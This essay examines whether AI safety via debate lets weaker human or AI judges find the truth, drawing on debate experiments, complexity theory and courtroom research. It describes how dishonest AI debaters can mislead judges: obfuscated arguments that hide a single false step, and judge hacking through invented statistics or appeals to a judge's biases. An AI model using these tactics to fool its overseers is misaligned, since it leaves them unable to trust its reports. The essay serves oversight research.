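# Does AI debate still work when human judges are outmatched by the debaters?

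## Debate as oversight, and two kinds of unequal contest

In AI safety, debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Both debaters outmatch the judge by design, and it is unsettled whether the judge can find the truth anyway. Lawyers have argued for generations about a similar question, whether a trial between two advocates uncovers the facts or just favors the better advocate.

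Something like debate is needed because of how companies train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a very common method, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. This works if people can recognise a good answer. They often can, even when they couldn't produce one themselves. Irving and colleagues note that anyone can judge a backflip by an oddly built robot, though nobody could demonstrate it. But some behaviour is too complicated for a person to follow, or contains a flaw too subtle to notice. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the same proposal, gives the example of an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

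If the people scoring a model's answers cannot tell true ones from false ones, their feedback trains the model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Using a second AI model as the scorer is cheaper but doesn't remove the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe how a model in training learns to exploit the systematic errors of the AI judge that scores it, which is usually called judge hacking. They expect this to be worst when the judge is the weaker of the two models.

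### How a debate runs

Debate gives the job of finding flaws to another AI system. In the original version, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, so the game is zero-sum. The judge can simply be told to pick the side that said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, one of the debaters, proposes Alaska. Bob, the other, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither the passport problem nor its solution, but each debater had a reason to look for the point they raised. The exchange stops when one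 debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, since switching counts as losing. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument and leaves out much that bears on the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer weather. This keeps the debate short enough for a person to judge, but the judge has to rely on the debaters to pick the line that matters.

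In the 2018 version, the debaters choose their own answers, but most experiments since then have assigned them. Michael and colleagues took questions with one correct and one incorrect answer and gave each debater one of the two at random. This ensures that one debater argues for the truth, and it lets the experimenters check the judge's verdict against the known correct answer, called the ground truth. But it also forces the other debater to defend something false, whether or not it would have said so unprompted. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid this by letting one model propose its own answer and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with it.

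Debate experiments vary considerably in design. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters argued for three rounds, writing simultaneously, with at most 150 words each per round. A tool marked quotations that matched the story word for word, and judges were told to trust only those. Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question but let the judge question the debaters and decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. In their main experiments, the debaters were people, many from a university debate team, standing in for future AI systems.

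In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated little-known scientific and technological developments before people without expertise in the subject or before weaker models. Each debater had three turns of about 100 words, and the researchers hid no text from anyone. So a judge in these experiments may lack information that the debaters have, or may be less capable than they are. It isn't obvious that a method that makes up for missing information would also make up for lesser ability.

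To train a model through debate, someone has to turn the judge's verdict into a reward. Kenton and colleagues did this with mathematics problems. One model wrote a solution in one role and attacked it in the other, and a weaker judge model voted eight times on each exchange. If six of the eight votes went to the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Training made the model more likely to produce whatever had won votes in either role, but did not change the judge. Irving and colleagues note that after training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running the debate.

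When debate is used in training, a judge who consistently falls for the same kind of bad argument does more than get individual questions wrong, because training then rewards the model for producing more of those arguments. Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether it holds in any particular setting as something to test.

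### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for testing whether a second debater helps. In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions and then decides. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge couldn't do well just by trusting the expert. They also doubled the consultant's length limits, so judges would have as much to read per round as in a debate.

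*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. The person hears one side and can ask follow-up questions, but no opponent is there to point out what the model left out. Unlike the consultant in the experiments, an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend a false answer half the time. Michael and colleagues added that instruction to make consultancy a worst case of training on human feedback.

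Elasky and colleagues think this can make the comparison too easy for debate, because a consultant that must defend an answer it would never have given is an artificially bad adviser. They prefer open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chose. This seems right to me for everyday use, though the worst case is also worth knowing if the worry is a model that misleads on purpose.

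### Two gaps

"Outmatched" can refer to two different inequalities, and it is easy to misread the evidence by running them together.

A contest can be unequal in two ways. One is a gap between the advocates, as when a tenant without a lawyer faces the landlord's lawyer at an eviction hearing. The judge may well know more housing law than either of them. The other is a gap between the advocates and the judge, as when a homeowner asks two structural engineers about a crack in the wall. One says the foundations are sinking and the other says the plaster has dried out. The engineers may be equally good, but the homeowner has to judge between them and can't check what either says.

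Irving and colleagues give a more hopeful example of the second gap, in which an amateur watches two professionals play Go and can guess the better player from who wins, without understanding the moves. But even a novice can count the score in Go, whereas the homeowner has no score and has to decide on the strength of the arguments.

Findings about one gap don't automatically carry over to the other. If expensive lawyers win more often than cheap ones, that is evidence that a surplus of skill on one side can move a verdict. It doesn't tell us whether a juror can choose sensibly between two equally skilled experts. The main kinds of evidence differ in which gap they vary:

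| Kind of evidence | Gap between advocates | Gap between advocates and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Studies comparing lawyers | Varies with who represents the defendant | Roughly constant, since the same courts hear all the lawyers |
| Juries hearing expert witnesses | Usually not the object of study | Varies with how technical the testimony is |
| Copies of one model debating before a weaker judge | Nominally zero | Varies with the choice of judge |
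| Matches between unequal debaters | Varies with the pairing | Shifts only as the debaters change, if the judge stays the same |

The experiments of Khan and colleagues cover the last two rows. Besides debates between copies of one model, they ran a tournament among 20 debaters of differing strength, built from four language models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten times in eleven. They also calculated separate ratings for each debater when arguing for correct and for incorrect answers. The difference between these two ratings measures how much being right helps a debater when skill is equal. Separating the effect of truth from the effect of skill in this way requires knowing which answer was correct.

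### Why courts, and where the comparison stops

OpenAI's announcement likened debate to "expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury". The analogy is appealing because courts have run contests between advocates for centuries, with real stakes and often with laypeople deciding. Michael and colleagues explain that both rest on the same reasoning, that if each side has a zealous advocate, the best evidence for each side should come out. They also list problems that critics raise, including differences in the advocates' skill and the prosecution's advantages in money and in access to police and forensic laboratories.

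Some countries rely instead on a neutral magistrate who runs the investigation. This option is of limited help with AI, because researchers don't yet know how to build an AI system that could be trusted in that role.

Most of the vocabulary comes from American criminal courts. The fact-finder is the judge or jury that decides what happened. In a bench trial, a judge does this without a jury (U.S. Department of Justice, *Legal Terms Glossary*). A public defender is a salaried lawyer in a public or publicly funded office that represents people who cannot pay. Appointed counsel is a private lawyer whom the court assigns, case by case, to such a person at public expense. Retained counsel is a lawyer the defendant chooses and pays. In a plea bargain, the defendant pleads guilty in exchange for a concession, such as a lesser charge or a recommendation of a lighter sentence.

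American states have had to provide lawyers for poor defendants facing serious charges since the Supreme Court decided *Gideon v. Wainwright* in 1963, but they do so very unevenly. In *State-Administered Indigent Defense Systems, 2013*, a federal survey of 28 states and the District of Columbia, Strong found that public defenders closed 67% of the cases, assigned private lawyers closed 20%, and contract lawyers closed most of the rest. Average caseloads ran from 50 per full-time lawyer in Minnesota to 590 in Arkansas. These averages mix serious and minor cases, but the lawyers in Arkansas plainly had far less time for each case.

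Court records have a serious gap as evidence about truth, though. Courts rarely find out whether they were right, while an experimenter who wrote the question already knows the answer. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, observe that no systematic method exists for checking a conviction, and that if one did, the errors wouldn't happen. They could estimate an error rate for death sentences, of at least 4.1%, only because an unusually large share of known exonerations comes from those cases. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, works around the missing answer by comparing the jury's verdict with the one the judge would have given.

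The other problem is that most criminal cases never reach a fact-finder. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*, which covers 66,662 federal cases from fiscal year 2025, 97.7% ended in a guilty plea and 2.3% went to trial. The count leaves out acquittals and dismissals, so it somewhat understates trials. Even among murder cases, only about a quarter went to trial. Defence lawyers therefore achieve much of what they do by negotiating with prosecutors. AI debate has no counterpart to this, because the debaters cannot settle and one of them has to lose.

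People who have thought about such contests hold roughly one of three views. The first is that the side arguing for the truth wins, because it will look for the flaw in its opponent's false claim, and even a weak judge can follow the flaw once someone has pointed it out. The second is that the side with more skill and resources wins, whether or not it is right. The third is that whether truth or skill wins depends on the rules, such as who speaks last, how long each side may talk and what the judge can check.

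## The view that truth wins before a weaker judge

The case for expecting truth to win starts from the debaters' unequal tasks. A debater defending a false answer has to make it fit everything the judge can check, while the opponent only has to find one place where it doesn't fit.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game about a photograph of a cat or a dog. Both debaters see the photograph and the judge doesn't. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel, and they can't fake it. Suppose Alice says, truthfully, that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its center. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the green thing is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to explain that too. Eventually they disagree about the color of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues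 report that when OpenAI staff played this informally, the honest player tended to win. They usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask questions, because inventing a detailed lie takes effort.

They also ran an automated version with handwritten digits, using an image classifier as the judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Part of this gain came from making the liar name its false digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won whenever the classifier guessed wrong, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%. In most successful lies, the liar claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have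 ink.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

The more ambitious claim is that debate also works when the full reasoning behind an answer is far too long for the judge to read. For example, eight boxes of light bulbs contain 18 faulty bulbs in total, but Alice claims there are 19. The judge has time to open only one box and can learn almost nothing about the total from it, so the judge can't check Alice's claim without an opponent's help. But Bob may challenge Alice, and each time he does, she has to split her count between two halves of the disputed boxes.

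```
Boxes 1-8: Alice says 19 (true count 18)
|-- Boxes 1-4: Alice says 10 (true count 9)    <- Bob challenges
|   |-- Boxes 1-2: Alice says 6 (true count 5)    <- Bob challenges
|   |   |-- Box 1: Alice says 4 (true count 3)    <- Bob challenges, judge opens
|   |   |-- Box 2: Alice says 2 (true count 2)
|   |-- Boxes 3-4: Alice says 4 (true count 4)
|-- Boxes 5-8: Alice says 9 (true count 9)
```

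Alice's halves have to add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one half is false. Bob picks a false half at each split until Alice has made a false claim about a single box. If Alice had given the true total, 18, she could have given the true count at every split, and her claim about any box Bob chose would have been correct. Doubling the number of boxes adds only one more challenge, so a million boxes would take about twenty challenges.

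Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some enormous number. Alice states the count, Bob repeatedly picks the half of the remaining range where she is wrong, and at the end the judge tests whether a single number is prime. For a 100-digit number, this takes about 330 challenges, even though nobody could list all the primes below it.

The same reasoning applies to other debates. A debate is a finite game in which one side wins and the other loses, and both sides see every move. In any such game, one side has a strategy that beats every reply. If both sides play perfectly, the side with that strategy wins, so a single debate shows which side has it. A judge without debaters would have to examine every reply to every statement. With ten possible statements per turn and ten turns, there are ten billion possible debates.

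But the one path is informative only because Bob chose it well. If he had challenged boxes 5 to 8, where Alice's count was true, she would have won with a false total. Irving and Askell (2019) argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that if good debaters can predict which arguments will win, the debate we see is evidence about all the debates we don't see. The judge therefore relies heavily on the loser having had no better argument to make.

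### What the mathematics proves

Irving and colleagues state the result in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, even if the evidence is hard to find. For example, checking a completed grid for a large sudoku is much easier than filling one in. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and, researchers believe, much more, such as working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

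Now let the judge be a fast program H that reads a question q, plus any statements by the debaters, and outputs yes or no. Adding debaters and turns extends what this judge can decide:

| Who argues | When the answer is yes | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) is yes | P |
| One AI | Some statement x makes H(q, x) yes | NP |
| Two AIs, one statement each | Some x makes H(q, x, y) yes for every reply y | A class that contains NP |
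| Two AIs, many turns | The same pattern of "some" and "every", continued | PSPACE |

The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a fast judge before whom optimal play gives the right answer, within a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question's length. The proof takes a few lines because textbooks already show that every PSPACE problem can take the alternating form in the last row. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge can read only part of the transcript, and that the number of places the judge has to look up grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

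This result is impressive, but it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge has limited computing power but never makes a mistake. The theorem also allows us to choose a judge to suit the problem, but we can't tailor human judges that way. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. They take it to show that, in principle, a supervisor's weakness need not limit what a well-trained system can honestly tell us. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving, still regard it as unclear whether debate works when the debaters' computing power is limited.

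The result is much weaker when debaters can only reveal individual facts, as in a model from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019). If the answer depends on N facts and each debater has N turns, truth wins because either debater alone can show the judge all the facts. With fewer turns, truth is no longer guaranteed to win. By contrast, Alice and Bob needed only three challenges for eight boxes because Alice had to commit to totals that Bob could attack.

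### Human debaters and a hidden story

Real people are neither optimal debaters nor perfect judges, so debate had to be tested on them. Michael and colleagues provided the first good evidence that debate helps human judges on a realistic task. They used questions about stories averaging about 28,000 characters, choosing ones that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotations, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were verbatim.

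Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round, and scored best by reporting honest probabilities. The researchers also ran the same two formats with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in place of the human experts, while keeping human judges.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
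|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human experts, judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys. The judges came fairly close to this after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story.

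An example picked by the researchers shows what the second debater contributes. The question asked why Pashkov, a Soviet spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. A good quotation supported the wrong answer, because Pashkov tells the Cubans that he favors "any disturbance close to the United States". In the debate, the honest debater responded with a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished 99% sure of the right answer. In the consultancy, the consultant used the same quotation to defend the wrong answer. When the judge asked what evidence the other side might use, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not the planted invoice. After a much longer exchange, the judge chose the wrong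 answer with 60% confidence, despite suspecting that the consultant was hiding something.

The researchers then tagged the causes of all the wrong verdicts with human experts, sometimes several per case. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Judges were also at fault in many debate errors, missing a clear argument in 38% and stopping after a single round in 25%.

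From this, Michael and colleagues predict that more skilled experts will make debate better and consultancy worse, because a better honest debater overlooks less evidence while a better dishonest consultant hides more of it. This matters because, if true, debate would improve as AI systems become more capable. Consistent with this, when more skilled humans replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 was also oddly bad at deceiving judges, who did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). And each format produced only about 25 errors, so the 46% and the 52% are each based on around a dozen cases.

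Greater skill also helps the dishonest debater, as the researchers acknowledge, and their error analysis can't show how much. Someone with the story in hand can easily find an argument that the honest debater missed, but it is much harder to identify a lie that nobody thought of and that would have worked. Some of the 84% may therefore reflect dishonest debaters who weren't very skilled.

The ten-point difference looks reasonably solid, though not certain. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so the mix of participants differed between formats. When they adjusted for who was judging, the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049).

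### What the argument needs

In the theorem, the judge is always right about the last step. The last step of a real debate may be harder to check than opening a box. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference, which the judge has to check without knowing what the words in it mean. They expect this to leave readers uneasy, and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough at checking such steps.

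Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training, so the worry is errors that all lean the same way. A low overall error rate isn't much protection against these. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that trained debaters could steer towards the questions that people get wrong. A judge who errs on one question in a hundred could then err in most debates.

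The judge also has to be willing to give up a mistaken belief. Irving and Askell suspect that debate corrects a judge's biases only above some threshold, and that below it debaters win by appealing to those biases. The New York experiment couldn't test this, because the judges had never seen the stories and nearly always started close to 50-50.

The question must also split into parts that the judge can check one at a time. Questions about counts split easily. A conclusion that rests on many overlapping clues may not, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives this as a reason why debate might fail. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) raises the related possibility that more complicated arguments are harder to defend whether or not they are true, which would put the honest debater at a disadvantage when the truth is complicated and the lie is simple.

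The debaters also have to be well matched. Irving and colleagues accept that if one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. They address this with self-play, in which copies of one model argue both sides.

Even a perfect match may not be enough, because Bob has to be able to find the flaw. In the bulb example he knew the true count for every group of boxes. If he had known only that 19 was wrong, he would have had to guess which half to challenge, and an equally ignorant Alice could have won by luck. The same problem arises with an obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate with reasonable effort. Both may know that the argument is wrong, but the judge has to decide without seeing where. Buhl and colleagues treat the absence of such arguments as a separate condition, which they hope to meet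 with a newer protocol designed to make them a losing strategy.

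## The view that the better advocate wins

Doubts about whether a contest between advocates finds the truth are much older than AI. Jerome Frank, who became a federal appeals judge in New York in 1941, set out a famous version in *Courts on Trial* (1949). Legal scholars mostly studied appeals, where judges argue about what the law means, but Frank thought they should look at trial courts, where a judge or jury can get the facts wrong. One of his chapters sets the "fight theory" of trials against the "truth theory", and *The value of truth* (Bankowski, 1981) calls it a "slashing attack on adversarial methods of trial".

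According to the fight theory, the facts come out best when each side's lawyer fights as hard as possible. Frank accepted that a partisan lawyer may dig up evidence that a neutral investigator would miss. But a lawyer who is trying to win will also coach friendly witnesses and try to make an honest but nervous witness look like a liar. Frank compared this to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation. He also worried that a party who can't afford an investigator may never find the evidence that would have won the case.

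Some courtroom tactics don't apply to AI debate. Debaters usually have the same source material, so neither can keep a document from the other, and there are no witnesses to coach. But a debater still gains whenever the judge becomes confused in its favor, and it gets the same reward for winning that way as for winning by being right.

### Why repeat players come out ahead

Frank mostly blamed the way lawyers behave. Galanter (1974), in *Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead*, explains why one side might keep winning even if the judges are impartial. It is one of the most influential articles ever written about law and society, as Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer note in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*

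Galanter divides the parties to lawsuits into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases. Someone injured in a car crash is a one-shotter, and the insurance company is a repeat player. The insurer wrote the policy, kept the records and already knows the right specialists. It can also risk losing any one case to do better across all of them, while the injured person may accept a low offer to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

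The insurer can also influence the rules. Suppose it faces two claims that raise the same legal question. One claimant is very sympathetic, and a court would probably rule in a way that helps every future claimant. The insurer pays that person well to settle and fights the other case. The sympathetic claimant has no reason to refuse, because they don't expect to be in court again. Courts can only rule on the cases that reach them, so over time the precedents come to favor the insurer, even if no judge favors it. Galanter cites a study of disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers, in which a manufacturer might spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a ruling to guide later cases.

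Giving the one-shotter a lawyer helps, but Galanter expects repeat players to get more out of their lawyers, because they buy more legal work and can plan ahead with the same people. A lawyer who represents hundreds of injured people also builds up experience, but professional ethics forbid sacrificing one client's case to get a better precedent for the rest. An insurer's lawyer can advise the insurer to drop a case for that reason.

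Galanter presents all this as conjecture, and his evidence was suggestive at best. In a sample of 7,900 civil cases from three cities, businesses and government bodies won more often as plaintiffs than individuals did. *'To Have and Have Not'*, which uses historical court records, finds that repeat players tended to be wealthier. But a party that brings only strong cases will win often even before a court that always finds the truth, and repeat players can be very selective. In Galanter's figures for the U.S. Supreme Court, the federal government appealed about a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, but that figure doesn't show how much of its success came from good lawyers and how much from good cases.

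In a debate experiment, the researchers usually choose the questions and assign the sides, so a debater can't settle its bad cases. But experience still matters. During training, a model may argue before the same judge thousands of times, and if the judge doesn't learn anything, only the debaters become repeat players. Self-play gives both debaters the same experience, so they gain an advantage over the judge but not over each other.

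### A false argument with one hidden error

At OpenAI, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano studied debates in which people argued about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when an iceberg melts, before judges who knew little physics. In the early, free-form debates, according to *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers added stricter rules to stop this. But Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could still often build obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find, and that the researchers had no fix for these.

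They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A standard test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody has publicly found the two primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime and offers an argument in two steps:

1. It has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X, apart from itself.

The dishonest debater picks X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two steps are equally likely to be wrong. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false, but not which. Anyone who could reliably identify a false step for any X could find the secret primes. So the honest debater can only say that there's a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can then say the same about the proof that the standard test works, and the judge hears each debater insist that the other has made an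 error, without being able to say where.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would survive a real debate. The honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, so someone would have spotted a mistake in the test. But they also give a recipe from formal logic that can hide the error as deeply as the dishonest debater likes. To defend a false claim F, take some statement A that seems as likely to be true as false. Assert A, and assert that if A is true then F is true. Then defend each of those two claims in the same way, using new statements B and C:

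```
F
|-- A
|   |-- if B, then A
|   |-- if (if B, then A), then A
|-- if A, then F
    |-- if C, then (if A, then F)
    |-- if (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F)
```

Exactly one of the four claims at the ends of the branches is false. If A is true, the false claim is in the lower pair, and C determines which one it is. If A is false, it's in the upper pair, and B determines which one. Neither debater knows whether A, B or C is true, so to them each of the four claims is equally likely to be the false one. Each further round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding the error. The honest debater has to guess at every split, as Bob would have had to if he hadn't known the true counts of the light bulbs.

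People arguing about physics in ordinary language can do much the same. The dishonest debater looks for supporting claims that sound like something an honest debater would say. Each claim would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about even odds of being true if it's wrong. After enough of these claims, the debater has probably made several useful false ones without knowing which.

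Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, so these traits don't reliably set them apart from dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments for two of the puzzles, and each reached about 30 steps with less than half the argument unfolded. The debaters barely disagreed at the ends of the branches, where the largest difference was between giving a claim a probability of about 100% and giving it 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure about a step, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

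Irving described these experiments in a March 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. He said the winning strategy was to "veer the debate into an area where everything is confusing", which sometimes led the judge to the wrong answer. He also said that theory hadn't predicted this, and that Barnes found it by watching people play. Barnes and Christiano, however, credit Irving and others with raising the general problem years earlier, and describe their own contribution as showing that people can often produce such arguments in practice.

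If this happens often, it removes much of the promise of the PSPACE theorem, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, we can trust essentially only the conclusions that the debaters could have verified with their own computing power. Both sides could then write out their full arguments for a checker to go through, so there would be little need for a debate.

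Limiting debate to arguments that a layperson can verify line by line would leave out a lot of what experts know. A good physicist may be right to feel 90% sure of an answer after a minute's thought, yet be unable to write down such an argument for it. The same is true of AI systems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that reasoning that is short in a form an AI can judge may be far too long to write out in a form a person can judge.

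A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. But obfuscation is hard to prove to a judge, because an expert's suspicion of it often rests on having solved many similar problems and having a feel for which approaches get messy.

It isn't clear how common obfuscated arguments are. The logical recipe shows that they can exist, and the physics debates show that motivated people can come up with them. But Barnes and Christiano give no win rate for the strategy, and they hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. Irving said in the interview that the problem remained unsolved. He said the paper on prover-estimator debate, the newer protocol meant to discourage such arguments, had turned out to contain a flaw, which he and his colleagues were working to fix.

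### How training finds the judge's mistakes

Obfuscated arguments can fool even a judge who makes no mistakes on the steps they check. Most judges do make mistakes, and judge hacking exploits the systematic ones.

Debaters can't plan around random errors, such as a tired judge misreading a sentence. But if a judge makes a systematic error, such as believing any claim that comes with a precise-looking statistic, sooner or later a debater will try an invented statistic and win, and training will make it more likely to do so again. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a judge has to hold up against the worst claims a debater could steer towards.

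Adding more judges works very well against random errors but does not correct shared ones. If eleven judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right almost 99% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. AI judges are often closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among copies of the same model, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means all the copies fail together. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family, and about 0.7 for the stronger MiniMax models. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

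Competition between debaters doesn't necessarily correct a judge's bias. In a market where most shoppers wrongly believe that dark honey is healthier than light honey, competition will make producers very good at selling dark honey cheaply. The market efficiently gives shoppers what they ask for, but they ask for it because of a mistake. Likewise, if a judge is biased, competition between debaters could produce ever better appeals to that bias.

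An honest debater has a reason to point out the judge's mistake, but doing so only helps the debater win if the judge accepts the correction. Supporters and sceptics of debate can agree about these incentives and still disagree about whether the correction will be more persuasive than the error. Sceptics expect that it often won't be, especially when the error is simple and the correction is long.

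### What would count against this view

Raw win rates can neither confirm nor refute Frank and Galanter's view, because strong parties choose their cases. A better test would compare equally strong cases argued by lawyers of different quality, ideally assigned at random. If the results hardly differed, the sceptics would be wrong about how much advocacy matters. A large difference would support them only in part, because good lawyers might mostly be helping people who deserved to win but would otherwise have lost.

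The most telling test of AI debate would keep the same judge while training the debaters to be increasingly persuasive. Sceptics predict that the advantage of arguing for the correct answer, measured in win rate, will eventually shrink. If it held steady or grew, including on questions where the judge starts with the wrong belief, that would be strong evidence against them. The optimists already have some evidence, since Kenton and colleagues found that adding an opponent during training made the judge harder to fool.

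But such a test means little unless the debaters are good at lying. Irving mentions a worrying sign in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, whose software marked genuine quotations for the judge. Honesty still won with that check switched off, when a skilled liar could have invented any quotation it needed and honesty should have had no advantage. Irving suspects that the models were bad at making up plausible lies, gave themselves away, or were inclined to tell the truth.

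Researchers could test obfuscation more directly by paying experts to build false arguments that are as hard to fault as possible, then giving equally good experts a reasonable amount of time to find the errors. If the second group usually found them, obfuscated arguments would seem to be a rare problem, at least among people.

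## The view that the rules of the contest decide

Frank and Galanter thought strong parties exploit the rules of a trial, while economists who model trials usually treat the rules as a choice the court can make well or badly. Both sides in these models are selfish, and neither being right nor being skilled is enough to win. The verdict also depends on who has to prove what, what the judge can verify, and what the judge concludes when neither side proves anything.

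### Why hiding evidence can fail

Suppose an inspector has graded a used car from A to D. The seller can show the certificate or keep quiet, but can't forge it. A seller with an A will show it. Buyers then know that a quiet seller has a B at best, so sellers with a B show theirs too, and the same reasoning continues down to D. Economists call this unravelling. The buyer learns the grade even though the seller only wants a high price, but this requires a buyer suspicious enough to assume that a quiet seller has the worst grade.

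Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition between the parties can replace this suspicion. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the condition, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. In a lawsuit, each piece of evidence helps one side or the other, so one of them will produce it. Even a naive judge, who never wonders what the parties have left out, then reaches the same decision as a judge who knows everything, which is very close to what supporters of AI debate hope for.

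But the parties must be unable to lie, and the judge must be able to rely on them to have the evidence. Vaccari (2023) notes that relying on interested parties works when misreporting is prohibitively expensive, but that it often isn't. Kim (2016), in *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test*, finds that if partisan experts can fabricate evidence, the court can learn nothing from them, because a favorable finding from a hired expert no longer means anything. Language models can easily fabricate evidence, which is why Khan and colleagues gave their judges a tool that marked genuine quotations.

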